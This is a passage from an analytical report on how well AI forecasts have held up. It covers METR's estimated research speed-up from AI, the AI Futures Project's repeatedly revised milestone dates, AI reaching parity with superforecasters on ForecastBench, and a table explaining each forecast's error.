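The judgement that AI was ahead of the scenario came from a different measure, the speed of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The scenario doesn't reach that speed-up until five months later.

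Mowshowitz also judged progress to be several months ahead of the scenario and was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already included an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

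Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about AI 2027 because its curve gives horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. Both conclusions can be right, since Naam's concerns the length of task that employees can delegate and expect to be completed 80% of the time, while the other concerns how fast models improve at a company that uses them heavily.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

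The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. By December 2025 they were later than when it published AI 2027, but each update in 2026 moved them earlier.

| Update | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
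| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher, a later and harder milestone, exists when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. By November the project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher before the date Kokotajlo had given in April for an Automated Coder, so the move from the third row to the fourth is larger than the move from the second to the third might suggest.

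*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's data. The new task suite showed a faster trend, and new models, including Opus 4.6, continued it. Kokotajlo shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. The update also cites the rapid spread of coding agents, with Claude Code earning more than $2.5 billion a year.

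Part of the change came from a lower threshold, not from the trend. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time. No measurement shows which threshold is correct, so a forecaster can get the trend right and still get the date badly wrong.

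In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, partly because they didn't know what horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. Their predicted dates became only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they had to explain a result that had been very unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

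The November update uses several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
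| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. They are not independent, though, because they draw heavily on data from Anthropic, and METR's heavily redacted assessment was the largest single reason the authors changed their minds.

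The last method is the most fragile. The AI Futures Project's model simulates many possible futures with different parameters, and the filter discards those in which the speed-up was smaller than METR's estimate implies. Since the model gave such a speed-up a very low probability, the forecast rests on unusual simulations. These may have the right parameters, but if the model failed because its equations are wrong, there is no particular reason to trust them. When the AI Futures Project also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later because growth was slower in the remaining simulations. The project looked for the cause of the original error but reached no firm conclusion.

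Overall, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

### When AI would match superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on questions about future events. By extending the trend in AI scores, the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, which was close to the right date.

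In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had already caught up in May on questions generated from data series, such as share prices. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

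Calling the systems "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling them equally accurate. In a test for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those of xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in seven. A test with more questions could still reveal a real difference.

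Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

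These objections matter a great deal to anyone choosing between an AI system and a team of superforecasters, but less for scoring the extrapolation, which projected the gap between AI systems and the same human forecasts on this benchmark. The projection was accurate to within about four months, with the gap narrowing slightly faster than projected.

Another objection is that the benchmark may reward systems for copying market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A system that copies the market will be about as accurate as the market, however poor its own judgement is. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and was no more accurate than the market, while superforecasters were more accurate.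 That test covers a single subject, and it doesn't show whether the top systems on ForecastBench also copy. If they do, the trend would be a poor guide to how well AI will forecast events that have no market.

### What went wrong in each forecast

The table also includes the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which is the clearest case of a forecast that assumed the wrong curve shape. Five of the table's rows depend on METR's time horizons during 2026, so one unexpectedly fast year accounts for several of the errors. The low forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency to extrapolate too slowly than their number suggests.

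| Forecast | Method | Span | Outcome | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020: transformative AI around 2050 | Computation needed, compared with what developers can afford | 30 years | Unresolved, but probably too late | Slope: algorithms improved faster |
| METR, March 2025: horizon doubles every 7 months | Straight line on a logarithmic scale | 11 months, to February 2026 | 3 hours forecast, about 12 measured | Slope |
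| AI 2027's graph, April 2025: 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | Shrinking doubling times | 9 months | About 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 | Slope: early doublings too fast |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches superforecasters around November 2026 | Line through benchmark scores | About a year | Likely parity in July 2026 | Slope slightly too low; doubts about the measure |
| METR staff, late 2025: 68% for passing 16 hours, 29% for 32 | Informal poll | About a year | Probably passed both | Slope, and an outdated starting point |
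| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Long-run trend, adjusted upward | 1 year | About 40 hours in November | Slope |
| *METR Time Horizons*, January 2026: slowdown in 2026 or 2027 | Limit on the growth of reinforcement learning | 1 to 2 years | No clear slowdown by November 2026 | Unresolved |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026: growth already past its inflection | S-curve fitted to hours | Weeks | Opus 4.6 far above the implied ceiling | Shape |
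| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Simulation | 3 months | METR's estimate implies about 1.7-fold | Unknown: parameters or structure |
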